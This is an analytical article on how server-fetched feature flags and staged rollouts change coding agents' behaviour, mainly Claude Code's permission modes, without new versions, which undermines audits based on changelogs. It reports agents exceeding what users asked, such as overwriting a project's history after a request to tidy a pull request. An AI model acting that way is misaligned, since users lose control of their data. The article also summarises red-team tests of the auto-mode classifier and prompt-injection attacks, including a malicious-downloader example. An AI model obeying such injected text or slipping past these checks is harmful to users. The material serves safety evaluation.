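# Server-side feature flags and staged rollouts as blind spots in changelog-based audits of AI agents

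## What are feature flags, staged rollouts and changelog-based audits?

A feature flag is a named switch that a program checks as it runs to decide which code to run next. Software companies use flags to ship unfinished work, run experiments and turn off features that break. A server-side flag gets its value from the vendor's servers, so the vendor can change what the program does on a customer's machine without changing the version number there.

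AI agents work this way too. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit a user's files and run commands. A value sent from a server can control important parts of their behaviour, including whether Claude Code starts a session set to ask before it acts. People who follow such an agent from outside often rely on its changelog, the public release notes for each version. But some changes in behaviour happen without a new version, so the changelog may omit them or put them on the wrong date. These changes can make an agent more cautious or less, and vendors have ordinary engineering reasons for making them this way.

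### The layers of an agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. It divides the harness into seven parts: the loop that alternates model calls with actions, the code that assembles each prompt and talks to the model's provider, the tools, the memory, the safety and permission checks, the machinery for running sub-agents, and the points where users can add extensions. The permission checks determine which actions run, which wait for the user's approval and which never run. The smallest harness in the study, that of the research program mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python, while those of the commercial agents reach a million lines.

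Users see little of the text that a coding agent sends to its model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, gave each the same short prompt and intercepted the first request it sent to its main model. In the request from Claude Code 2.1.243, the user's prompt made up 0.03% of the text, while the definitions of 20 tools took up 57,346 of the 74,078 characters.

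So an agent's behaviour has several sources, and different people can change them.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who can change it | Needs a new version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed code | The harness on the user's machine, with its built-in defaults | The vendor | Yes |
| Local settings | Permissions and preferences in files on the machine | The user or the user's employer | No |
| Server-side flags | Values that choose between pieces of installed code | The vendor | No |
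| Prompts sent from a server | Instructions for the model that are not in the installed program | The vendor | No |
| Server-run checks | Reviews of requests or actions on the vendor's machines | The vendor | No |
| Model | The replies and tool calls on which the harness acts | The model's provider | No |

Settings delivered remotely are not always controlled by the vendor. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has settings files for the user, the project, the user's private copy of the project and the organisation, and an organisation can also have Claude Code fetch its settings from Anthropic's servers at startup and then every hour. The organisation writes these settings itself, and it can run the command `claude doctor` to check whether the fetch worked and whether an older, cached policy still applies.

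The model is the hardest layer for outsiders to pin down. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of errors in an agent benchmark, had to correct its results by replaying recorded tool calls. Nobody could regenerate the original runs because the model provider offered no fixed model version and no way to control the randomness.

The boundaries between layers also move. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses with snapshots of the same harnesses from a quarter earlier and found that rules of behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration. Configuration isn't always remote, but a server can supply a single value much more easily than a rewritten program.

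### Kinds of flag

According to *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019), the photo site Flickr was the first to use feature flags for continuous delivery, in 2009. Continuous delivery is the practice of shipping small changes as soon as they are ready.

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, sorts flags by how long they last and how readily their values must change. A release flag hides unfinished code, which ships to everyone switched off, and Hodgson recommends deleting the flag after a week or two. An experiment flag splits users at random between versions for an A/B test and keeps the same configuration for hours or weeks, until the results are meaningful. An ops flag lets operators quickly disable a feature that causes problems, and permanent ops flags are called kill switches. A permission flag gives a feature to particular users, such as paying subscribers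 or the company's own staff, and can last for years.

These types of flag look much alike from outside, and one feature can pass through several of them. Hodgson gives the example of a shop's panel of recommended products, which starts behind a release flag, moves behind an experiment flag so that the team can see whether it raises revenue, and ends behind a kill switch for days of heavy load. The code that checks the flag never has to change, so a flag's presence in a program is weak evidence of how its owner is currently using it. The flag may no longer be in use at all. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (2026) describes flags as easy to add and easy to forget.

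For an audit, where a flag's value comes from matters more than the flag's purpose. At one end of the range, a developer writes the value into the source code or the compiler sets it during the build, and it cannot change until the next version. At the other end, the program fetches the value from a server while it runs, but still needs a built-in default to fall back on. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server software, keeps a table of such defaults in its source code.

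Claude Code appears to use both methods. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter of an unofficial guide to a circulated copy of its source code, counts 89 flags that the compiler resolves at build time. Another chapter, *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, describes flags delivered through GrowthBook, a flag-management service. Both chapters are a third party's reading of one snapshot, and the count may have changed since.

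### How a rollout picks its accounts

A staged rollout turns a feature on for a growing share of users, such as 5%, then 10%, and eventually everyone. Spotify's *What is a Bucket Hashing?* points out that the system usually doesn't need to store a list of who is included, because it can recompute each account's membership when needed.

GrowthBook's *Build Your Own SDK*, a specification for programmers who want to connect a new language to the service, gives the arithmetic in full. The software joins the flag's name to the account's identifier and puts the combined text through a hash function. A hash function turns text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Dividing that number by 10,000 and keeping the remainder leaves a bucket from 0 to 9,999:

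bucket = hash(flag name + account identifier) mod 10,000

The flag is on if the bucket lies below a threshold, which is 10,000 times the rollout share. (GrowthBook's current method hashes twice, and its older one had only 1,000 buckets. It also admits an account that sits exactly on the threshold. None of this alters the idea.)

Accounts running the same version can get a feature at different times. If an account's bucket for a flag is 734, the flag is off at a 5% rollout, where the threshold is 500, and on at 10%, where the threshold is 1,000. It stays on at 25%, 50% and 100%, because the threshold only rises and the account's bucket doesn't change. An account in bucket 212 has the feature from the first day, while one in bucket 9,120 doesn't get it until the share passes 91.2%.

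Datadog documents the same property for its own flag service, where users in the group at 30% are still in it at 50%. *How Evaluation Works*, from the competing service Statsig, describes a rollout that goes from 50% down to 0% and back to 50%, and reaches the same half of the users both times. This holds only while the team reuses the same rule, because Statsig hashes the identifier with a random string, or salt, and each rule has its own. Assignments can be less stable in experiments. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* warns that lowering and then raising the traffic of a running experiment may move a user to a different version.

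Because the hash includes the flag's name or salt, an account's bucket for one flag is independent of its bucket for another. If a program has ten unrelated flags, each on for half of its users, the chance that two accounts have the same ten values is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. If each flag is on for 10% of users instead, two accounts agree on any single flag with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all ten about 14% of the time.

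Services differ in how they handle an account with no identifier. GrowthBook leaves it out of the rollout. Statsig hashes the empty value like any other, which puts all such users in one bucket. Cloudflare assigns it at random, so the feature can appear and disappear for the same person. An auditor who tests a fresh installation without logging in could encounter any of these behaviors, unless the program generates an identifier for the device.

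Feature flag services often apply targeting rules before a percentage. These rules test information the service has about the user. GrowthBook's examples include the customer's plan and country, and its specification has operators for comparing version numbers. Statsig checks the rules from top to bottom and applies the percentage only to users who meet a rule's conditions, so "10%" may mean a tenth of the paying customers in one country who have a recent version. If a rule targets by version, an update can flip a flag even if the code behind the flag is identical in both versions.

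The program reuses values it has already fetched instead of contacting the server every time it reaches a switch. Under GrowthBook's specification, it treats those values as fresh for 60 seconds. After that, it uses the stale values immediately while fetching new ones in the background, and a failed fetch must never stop the program. Developers can also build a fallback set of values into the program, which GrowthBook uses only if the download fails and the cache holds nothing usable. A vendor can choose other intervals, but a change still reaches different machines at slightly different times, and a machine cut off from the server keeps using old or default values.

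### Why engineers separate shipping from switching on

Hodgson describes release flags as the most common way of "separating [feature] release from [code] deployment". There is a strong case for them in software that runs on other people's computers, because users choose when to update and a fix helps only those who install it. A kill switch can turn a faulty feature off on every connected machine the next time it fetches its flag settings. A staged rollout limits the damage earlier. In Hodgson's example, a team turns on a new algorithm for 1% of users, compares them with the other 99%, and expands the rollout only if nothing has got worse.

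Companies also switch things on selectively because they are bad at guessing what will work. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, report that more than half of ideas generally fail to bring a meaningful improvement, and that the largest technology firms run hundreds of experiments on millions of users every day. Random assignment is what makes the answers credible, because the two groups then differ only by chance and by the change itself. (Whether the way an agent works is a fair subject for such tests is a separate, ethical question.)

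Flags also create problems inside the company, because each one adds another state to test and a team can lose track of what is live. Hodgson therefore advises developers to keep flag values in source control next to the code where they can, so that they can see the state of a flag in any earlier release and recreate it. Where the values change at run time, Hodgson wants the running system to show its current flag values to operators, just as it shows its version number. This advice is for a company's own staff, but an outside auditor would want the same information.

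### The changelog-based audit

In a changelog-based audit, an outsider uses a product's public release notes to reconstruct how its behaviour changed. The auditor collects the entries, picks out those relevant to the question (such as what the agent may do without asking), records the version and date of each, and reads the sequence as a history. The method costs little, reaches back to the first release, and needs no help from the vendor. It suits researchers comparing agents and companies deciding what their staff may run.

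Audits of other public documents are closely related to changelog-based audits. Soldani (2026) wrote *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* for practitioners accountable for what the agent does. Soldani checked each statement about the product against Anthropic's documentation as it stood on 12 November 2026 and tied the book to one version, 2.1.322. The cited pages contain 63 notes about release-specific behaviour, across roughly 160 releases. Soldani acknowledges the method's limit: "Documentation is not a running system." The book leaves open six claims that only a running installation could settle.

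*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with developers, and finds that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. Seven experts annotated 45 fields for each agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Outsiders rely on documents largely because that is what they can get.

Anyone who builds a history of an agent from release notes assumes, usually without saying so, that each version number corresponds to one behaviour. Let B be the agent's behaviour, v its version, s the user's local settings, a the account and t the date. The layers in the table make behaviour a function of all four, B(v, s, a, t), but the auditor treats it as B(v), or as B(v, s) if careful. This assumes that two accounts on the same version get the same agent, and that one account gets the same agent on Monday and on Friday.

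"One behaviour" means that the odds of an agent behaving in a given way stay the same across accounts and dates until the next version ships. The output need not be identical, since agents vary from run to run anyway. In the experiments of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), rerunning the same configuration changed whether the agent finished in 42% of configurations. The assumption can fail badly in ordinary web products, where combinations of features and experiments can produce billions of versions of one product, according to Larsen and colleagues.

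Careful research depends on the same assumption. Paixão and colleagues went beyond release notes by running each release, and found that Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool and that 2.1.70 restored them a day later. This works very well for changes that come with a version. But they ran each release only once, which records one set of flag values, and they note that a feature flag or a default setting can decide whether a piece of text goes to the model. Running an old release again may not recover the original values either, because a release that fetches its flags today gets today's values, which may differ from those its first users had. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) proposes dating changes by comparing the code that agents contributed before and after a new model came out, because models have clear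 release dates. If the vendor also changed a flag in those weeks, researchers using this comparison would attribute both effects to the model.

Suppose a vendor ships version 3.0 of an agent on 1 March with a new check that makes the agent ask before it deletes files. The check is behind a server-side flag that is initially off. The vendor turns the flag on for 5% of accounts on 10 March, for 10% on 17 March and for everyone on 2 April. The release notes for 3.0 list the check as new, so an auditor who reads them dates the change to 1 March for all users. In fact, the account in bucket 212 got the check on 10 March, the one in bucket 734 on 17 March, and the one in bucket 9,120 on 2 April. On 5 April the vendor discovers that the check freezes some sessions and uses the flag as a kill switch. Once a machine fetches the new value, the agent on it deletes files without asking again, but the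 changelog still lists the check under 3.0.

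## How does a fetched flag decide whether Claude Code asks first?

Claude Code's choice of permission mode at the start of a session is a real example of the same problem, and Anthropic has documented it in unusual detail. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files freely but asks before most edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, it first applies any rules the user has written, then allows reads and edits inside the project and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, target unrecognised systems or go beyond what the user asked for. A third mode, `bypassPermissions`, skips almost all of these checks.

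The status bar always shows users their own mode, and Claude Code displays a notice the first time its default puts someone in auto mode. But an outsider can't tell from a version number which mode other people's sessions start in.

### The starting order

According to the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a new terminal session takes its mode from the first of these that applies:

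1. an option typed at launch, such as `--permission-mode auto`
2. the value of `permissions.defaultMode` in a settings file
3. the built-in default.

Two exceptions apply to project settings files. If one specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting, skips the user's own settings file and goes to the third step. If one specifies `bypassPermissions`, the session starts in Manual. A newly downloaded repository therefore can't put the agent into either of its two least restrictive modes.

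"Built-in default" is Anthropic's name for the third step, and it's a slightly misleading one. In August and September the installed program contained the code for both outcomes, but it needed a fetched flag before it would choose auto mode. Anthropic's rules for that period form a list in which the first matching row decides:

| Condition | Starting mode |
|---|---|
| Any settings file disables auto mode | Manual |
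| Flag fetching is off | Manual |
| First session after an installation, or after an upgrade to a version that adds the auto default (unless a fresh installation gets its flags in time) | Manual |
| Scripted run, through `claude -p` or the Agent SDK | Manual |
| Access through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS or a Claude apps gateway | Manual |
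| Pro, Max or Team plan, in a terminal or the VS Code editor | Auto |
| Enterprise plan or API key | Manual |

Only one row leads to auto mode, and it also requires at least version 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux (including Linux under Windows) or 2.1.233 on native Windows. Even then, a session falls back to Manual if its model doesn't support auto mode.

Flag fetching can be off for reasons that have nothing to do with permissions. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists four variables that stop it, among them `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` and `DO_NOT_TRACK`, which people set to avoid sending usage data. Claude Code checks only whether `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` has a value, so setting it to 0 disables telemetry just as setting it to 1 does. Claude Code also skips the flag fetch when it reaches the model through a cloud provider or through a Claude apps gateway, a server that a company puts between its staff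 and the model.

The flags mattered even more in VS Code. Anthropic says that with fetching off, the extension ignored every settings file when it chose the starting mode. A user's saved preference should outrank a default, but the extension read that preference only when flag fetching worked.

### One version, several starting modes

An auditor might test version 2.1.250 in early September, on a Linux machine with a Pro subscription and no mode configured, to see whether it asks before it acts.

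The auditor upgrades from a version that didn't have the auto default. The first terminal session starts in Manual because the program has to pick a mode at startup, and the flags arrive only later in the session. The second session starts in auto mode, although the version, settings and account haven't changed. A script that calls `claude -p` still starts in Manual, as does every ordinary terminal session with telemetry off. A colleague with an Enterprise account also gets Manual every time on the same version.

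All of these observations are correct, and an auditor could report any one of them as "version 2.1.250 starts in Manual mode" or "version 2.1.250 starts in auto mode".

The first-session effect is a particular problem for careful testers, because good practice is to build a clean machine for each run so that earlier runs don't affect it. Every session on a clean machine is a first session, so a tester who worked this way in a terminal could have run the program a thousand times without seeing the mode in which most subscribers' sessions began. An audit that runs every release once, as Paixão and colleagues did to collect prompts, has the same weakness if each run follows a new installation.

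The effect isn't fully consistent either. Anthropic says that after a fresh installation, the VS Code extension and scripted runs can still receive the flags before the program selects a mode. Two otherwise identical first sessions in VS Code could therefore start in different modes because one had a faster connection.

Manual mode also behaves differently in a script, where nobody is present to answer. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user about any call that needs approval. Anthropic says that scripted runs deny such calls unless the developer has arranged for something to approve them.

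### From August to October 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team customers, and a later note on the same announcement gives 10 July as the date of general availability. Auto mode was not the default for anyone until August, so users had to choose it before then.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already set a different default would keep it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode would stay optional for Enterprise customers, API users and customers of the cloud providers, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to make it their default "in the coming month".

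This took about seven weeks. On 25 September, according to its release notes, Anthropic (2026) made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on outside providers or with telemetry off, and on 28 September it extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan and provider. In the November edition of its documentation, Anthropic ties the general rule to version 2.1.283. Sessions in organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration (HIPAA is the US law on health-record privacy) still start in Manual unless someone chooses otherwise.

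From version 2.1.283 on, neither the plan nor the flag fetch determines how an interactive session starts. The table above therefore applies only to older versions, but it still matters to anyone reconstructing what happened in August and September.

On 29 September Anthropic made scripted runs, through `claude -p` or the Python version of the Agent SDK, start in auto mode too, but only on outside providers or with telemetry off. On 16 October it moved these runs back to Manual. In the two and a half weeks between, a script that fetched no flags could start in auto mode, while the same script with flags started in Manual. Flags had had the opposite effect on terminal sessions in early September.

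The table below shows how these changes affect six kinds of session, assuming the user always has the latest version and a supported model, has not configured a mode, and is past the first session.

| Session | Early September | 29 September to 15 October | From 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro plan, terminal, flags fetched | Auto | Auto | Auto |
| Pro plan, terminal, telemetry off | Manual | Auto | Auto |
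| Enterprise plan, terminal | Manual | Auto | Auto |
| Amazon Bedrock, terminal | Manual | Auto | Auto |
| `claude -p`, flags fetched | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| `claude -p`, telemetry off | Manual | Auto | Manual |

On 22 October, Anthropic added a further notice to the August announcement, about products other than Claude Code. From the following week, most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode for people on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations changed. In Claude Code, Enterprise customers' interactive sessions had already been starting in auto mode since late September.

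### Is the new default more or less cautious?

Anthropic argues that the August change made the agent safer, even though auto mode asks less often, because people who face many permission prompts stop reading them. By Anthropic's figures, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many users also skipped the prompts entirely before the default changed, when a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`.

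The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

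In Anthropic's head-to-head counts, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Both therefore blocked 137, and neither blocked 110. If testers had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode's classifier, the two together would have caught 943 commands (89.6%) in this experiment, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

It is unclear how far that result carries over to real work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer who could damage a production database with one command, but people tend to pay more attention when they know they are being evaluated. The gap is so large that having nothing at risk would need to have a very strong effect on the testers for the gap to close for the average user in real work. But we can infer little from an average about the minority who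 do read each prompt.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or tasks. Any difference in how the safety systems flag the two modes would also affect the result.

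Anthropic says two outside firms tested auto mode under attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old classifier had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Holding back some attacks was sensible because it helps distinguish a general improvement from a patch for known examples. Because Apollo built the attacks to defeat the classifier, the 7% isn't an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use.

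The second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attempt succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with that agent's automatic review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. But even with every check off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, which is about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to prevent, and the test is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance to these 72 scenarios, which Trajectory Labs had tuned against an older Claude model.

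In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people for constant approval, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which each step looks like routine setup. In his example, an agent follows a software package's instructions to download some model files before running the tests, using a malicious downloader that sends out all the data it can reach. Willison would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

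Anthropic had earlier been more guarded. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

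The 17% and the 11% don't measure progress, because the tests covered different actions and different classifiers. The earlier classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while by September the default was Sonnet 5. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205, which came before any version that could start in auto mode by default. Anthropic later loosened the rule on pushing code to allow pushes to nearly any branch of the current repository, and tightened others, such as the rule on requesting credentials from a cloud machine. Each result applies only to the classifier in use at the time, and by late September version numbers were an even poorer guide to much of the checking, because it had moved elsewhere.

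### Checks that run on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers. Anthropic says a session that would have started in auto mode then starts in Manual, even if the user asked for auto mode at launch. The server can also reject auto mode for a single account. In either case, auto mode stays off until the session ends, so a user may need to open a new session after the service comes back. An auditor could therefore see the same account on the same version start in auto mode in the morning and in Manual in the afternoon.

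This is a kill switch that turns auto mode off and brings back the prompts. If the experiment with the paid testers is even roughly right, using it would let more dangerous commands through among people who click "approve" out of habit, even though returning to prompts seems cautious. It would help people who read the prompts.

The server also evaluates individual actions. At first, Claude Code sent a separate request to a classifier model for each action that needed review. The request contained the pending action and part of the session's transcript, and Claude Code waited for the answer. Anthropic could already influence this process remotely, because a classifier model configured on its servers overrode the default.

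Under the newer arrangement, Claude Code has the server check actions as part of its ordinary requests to the main model. Anthropic gives the minimum version as 2.1.271 for terminal sessions on subscription plans, 2.1.278 for terminal sessions on Enterprise plans and API accounts, and 2.1.281 for the desktop app. On a direct connection to Anthropic, sessions with the right version still get the check only "as Anthropic rolls it out". Anthropic made the check the default on 19 September for API and Enterprise users and for customers of the cloud providers, and on 24 September for direct connections with telemetry off. Users can see whether their session has it in the "Auto mode server" row of Claude Code's status screen.

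One of three things can then happen to an action:

- The server returns a verdict, and the verdict decides.
- The server doesn't review the session at all, for example because a company's gateway strips out the request for review. Claude Code goes back to sending its own classifier requests.
- The server reviews the session but gives no verdict on this action, perhaps because the check timed out. Claude Code denies the action, and after ten such responses in a row it can stop the agent's turn.

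Anthropic says that since 23 September, read-only and sandboxed shell commands also wait for review in sessions where the check runs on the server, and the server can block them. (A sandboxed command runs with limits on what it can reach.) Two people using the same version in auto mode could therefore see the same command run in one session and be blocked in the other.

Anthropic also slightly narrowed its description of what the classifier reads. In September it said without qualification that the classifier doesn't see the results of tool calls, which keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching it directly. In November it said this only of the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends. The server-side check may work the same way, but the November wording doesn't establish that.

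### Turning the flags off

A researcher who wants a stable object of study can stop the program from fetching flags. On 6 November Anthropic added a variable for this, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`. With it set, telemetry stays on and every flag takes the value written into the installed program. In the notation of the previous section, this removes one way in which behaviour *B* can depend on the account and the date.

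This setting makes it much easier to compare two releases. If both run with their built-in values, a difference in the results can't come from a flag that Anthropic changed between the tests. The setting is also useful to companies that don't want their tools to change without an upgrade.

But most subscribers don't use an agent without fetched flags. In September Anthropic listed more than a dozen features that a session lost with fetching off. Some are conveniences, such as controlling a session from another device. Others affect the agent's work. On Windows machines with a program called Git Bash installed, Claude Code didn't get its PowerShell tool by default and ran its commands through Git Bash. Claude Code would normally have left out a faulty description of an outside tool, but with fetching off, the description made the whole request to the model fail. The list has changed with later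 releases. For instance, a guided setup that gives auto mode information about a user's systems needed flag fetching in September, but since 19 October it has also worked with telemetry off.

The server is still involved when the flags are turned off. Anthropic says that, from version 2.1.282, a session that fetches no flags requests server review of its actions by default.

The release of 6 November changed how such sessions handle a call that the server can't check. Previously, Claude Code could fall back on its own classifier. According to Anthropic, it now asks the user about the call or denies it when telemetry or feature flags are off, while sessions on Amazon Bedrock and the other two large cloud services keep the old behaviour. The new variable arrived on the same day as this rule, so a researcher who sets the variable to keep the agent's behaviour from changing also puts the agent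 under the rule. If the server-side check often fails during a test, for example because of a company gateway, the agent will ask about or deny more calls than it does in ordinary use.

Researchers can control the classifier and the starting mode as well as the flags. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER` to 0 makes Claude Code use its own classifier requests, and since version 2.1.302 another variable chooses the model that answers them. A debug log shows which model Claude Code called, so someone else could repeat the test with the same classifier. The results would apply to users whose actions go to the server-side check only if the two classifiers behave alike, which a researcher would have to test separately. Similarly, passing `--permission-mode` at launch sets the starting mode but can't reveal which mode users get when they don't choose one.

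An auditor cannot correct for all this by treating an agent without flags as the more cautious version of the product, because the effect of turning telemetry off has varied since August. In early September, it moved a subscriber's terminal session from auto mode to Manual. In early October, it moved a scripted run from Manual to auto mode, and by the end of that month it made no difference to the starting mode of either.

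## What do other agents load from a server?

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source code, so most of what outsiders know about its flags comes from its documentation. OpenAI's Codex is easier to study because its client, the program on the user's machine, is open source. Anyone can read the code that contacts OpenAI's servers and see that it fetches, among other things, the instructions that tell the model how to behave.

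### Codex's model list

Codex uses a list of models, with an entry for each that includes its context window (how much text it can handle at once) and the levels of reasoning effort a user can choose. In December 2025 a change to Codex's code, *override instructions using ModelInfo (#7754)*, added a field called `base_instructions` to the entries that OpenAI's server sends, and included a test that Codex passes the server's text to the model. The following month, OpenAI explained that Codex uses these instructions unless the user has set `model_instructions_file`, which points to the user's own file. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July 2026 no code referred to the prompt templates from earlier versions, though they were still in the source tree.

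Another code change, *clean models manager (#9168)*, contains the whole refresh procedure as it stood in January 2026:

1. Codex starts with a list bundled into the program.
2. If the user has logged in with an API key, or the remote list is switched off, Codex stops there.
3. Otherwise it looks on the disk for a list saved from an earlier download, and uses it if it is recent enough.
4. If it finds none, it downloads the list from OpenAI and saves it with the time and an ETag, a short label that identifies that version of the list. If the download fails, Codex logs an error and carries on with the list it has.
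5. During the session, OpenAI's replies can include the ETag of the current list. If it differs from the saved one, Codex downloads the list again, however recent the saved copy is.

The fifth step lets the list change while someone is working. Codex looks up the model's entry again at each turn, but this code doesn't show whether new instructions take effect in a running session or only in the next one. Because of the second step, two people on the same version could have different instructions if one had signed in with a ChatGPT account and the other with an API key. OpenAI later retired the switch for the remote list, and a later version of the code keeps the switch's name only so that old settings files still load.

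The list could also determine which model people used. If a ChatGPT user hadn't picked a model, the January code used `codex-auto-balanced` when the list offered it and GPT-5.2-Codex otherwise. OpenAI could therefore have moved all of these users to another model by adding one entry to the list on its server.

According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI uses the list to adjust prompts, reasoning levels, tool modes and even the generation of multi-agent tools for each new model, without shipping a new client. Some of these settings directly affect autonomy. For example, the list describes the reasoning level "ultra" as maximum reasoning with automatic delegation to sub-agents, so a user who seems to be asking only for more reasoning also gets an agent that delegates work.

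Even a number in the list can affect behaviour. *Codex CLI Model Catalogue Architecture* (Vaughan, 2026) describes reports from late April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had a context window of 272,000 tokens in the bundled list, 400,000 after the refresh and 1 million where users had overridden it. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Codex replaces a conversation with a summary when its length nears a limit derived from this number. Installations that used the bundled figure summarised sooner than necessary, and those set to 1 million summarised too late, which caused turns to fail. The status display could also show a different figure from the one Codex was using.

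Codex users can check the list by running `codex debug models`, which prints the list in use, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*. Adding `--bundled` prints only the copy inside the program. Any difference between the two comes from the server or the user's own settings. Vaughan adds that a user can supply a complete list through the `model_catalog_json` setting, which takes precedence over both copies. A researcher who sets this and a private instructions file controls most of what the list would otherwise change, but not the model itself.

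Codex also has ordinary feature flags, which depend less on a server than Claude Code's do. In one 2026 version of the source code, each flag starts from a built-in default, which the user's settings and command-line options can override. The code that combines these values takes nothing from a server. The command `codex features list` shows every known flag and its current state. But OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes some features, including control of the computer's screen and browser, as subject to "rollout availability", so OpenAI evidently has another way to decide who gets them.

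### A rule about commits

A commit saves a set of changes to a project's history in the version-control program git. In April 2026, every prompt in Barbaste and colleagues' sample that mentioned git included a rule against the agent committing on its own initiative. In July, Codex's instructions for GPT-5.2 still had this rule, those for GPT-5.5 no longer had it, and those for GPT-5.6 didn't contain the word "commit". Two people running the same version of Codex could therefore have agents with different instructions about commits if they chose different models.

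Barbaste and colleagues think OpenAI removed the rule because newer models follow it without being told. This is plausible, especially since the newer prompts also dropped the instruction not to fix unrelated bugs, but the source code doesn't include OpenAI's reasons.

OpenAI removed the rule against committing from Codex's prompt and did not replace it with a flag. One passage of the study reports that a flag named `codex_git_commit` "now governs commit behavior", but a later, more exact passage says that the flag briefly controlled how Codex attributed commits and that nothing used it by July. An earlier version of the source code supports the later passage. In that version, the flag was off by default and only added guidance on attribution to the model's instructions. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the attribution feature to 17 February 2026. Codex prompts the model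 to add a line naming Codex as co-author, and the user can reword the line or turn it off.

Removing the rule doesn't necessarily let Codex commit. Codex's sandbox keeps a project's `.git` folder, where git stores its history, read-only even if the agent can write to the rest of the project. A sandboxed agent would have to leave the sandbox to commit, whatever its instructions. The instructions matter much more for people who run Codex with the sandbox off.

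Prompts can also describe protections that don't exist. OpenCode, an open-source agent, tells its model that the edit tool will return an error if the model hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks what the model has read. A rule in a prompt shows an auditor what the vendor wants the model to do or believe, but the auditor needs to look elsewhere to find out what the program enforces.

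Mistral went further with its agent, Vibe, than OpenAI did with Codex. Mistral deleted a "Never Commit" rule, and the prompt now tells the model how to commit. The company listed this in its changelog as a loosening of the constraint, so a changelog-based audit would find it. For Codex, a reader of the public repository can see when OpenAI added each set of instructions to the bundled list. Users may have received them on a different date, because OpenAI's server could have sent the same text earlier or replaced it later.

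### Gemini CLI, Vibe and the community agents

Google's Gemini CLI is also open source. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, the program starts with built-in defaults, which local settings files can override. A code change in the public repository also lets a remote experiments service set the thresholds for masking tool output (hiding long results from the model to save space). If no remote value arrives, the program uses its local defaults.

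This flag affects what Gemini CLI's model remembers, not which actions need approval. The code change doesn't show whether the same service can alter tools or approvals, or whether users can refuse the values it sends.

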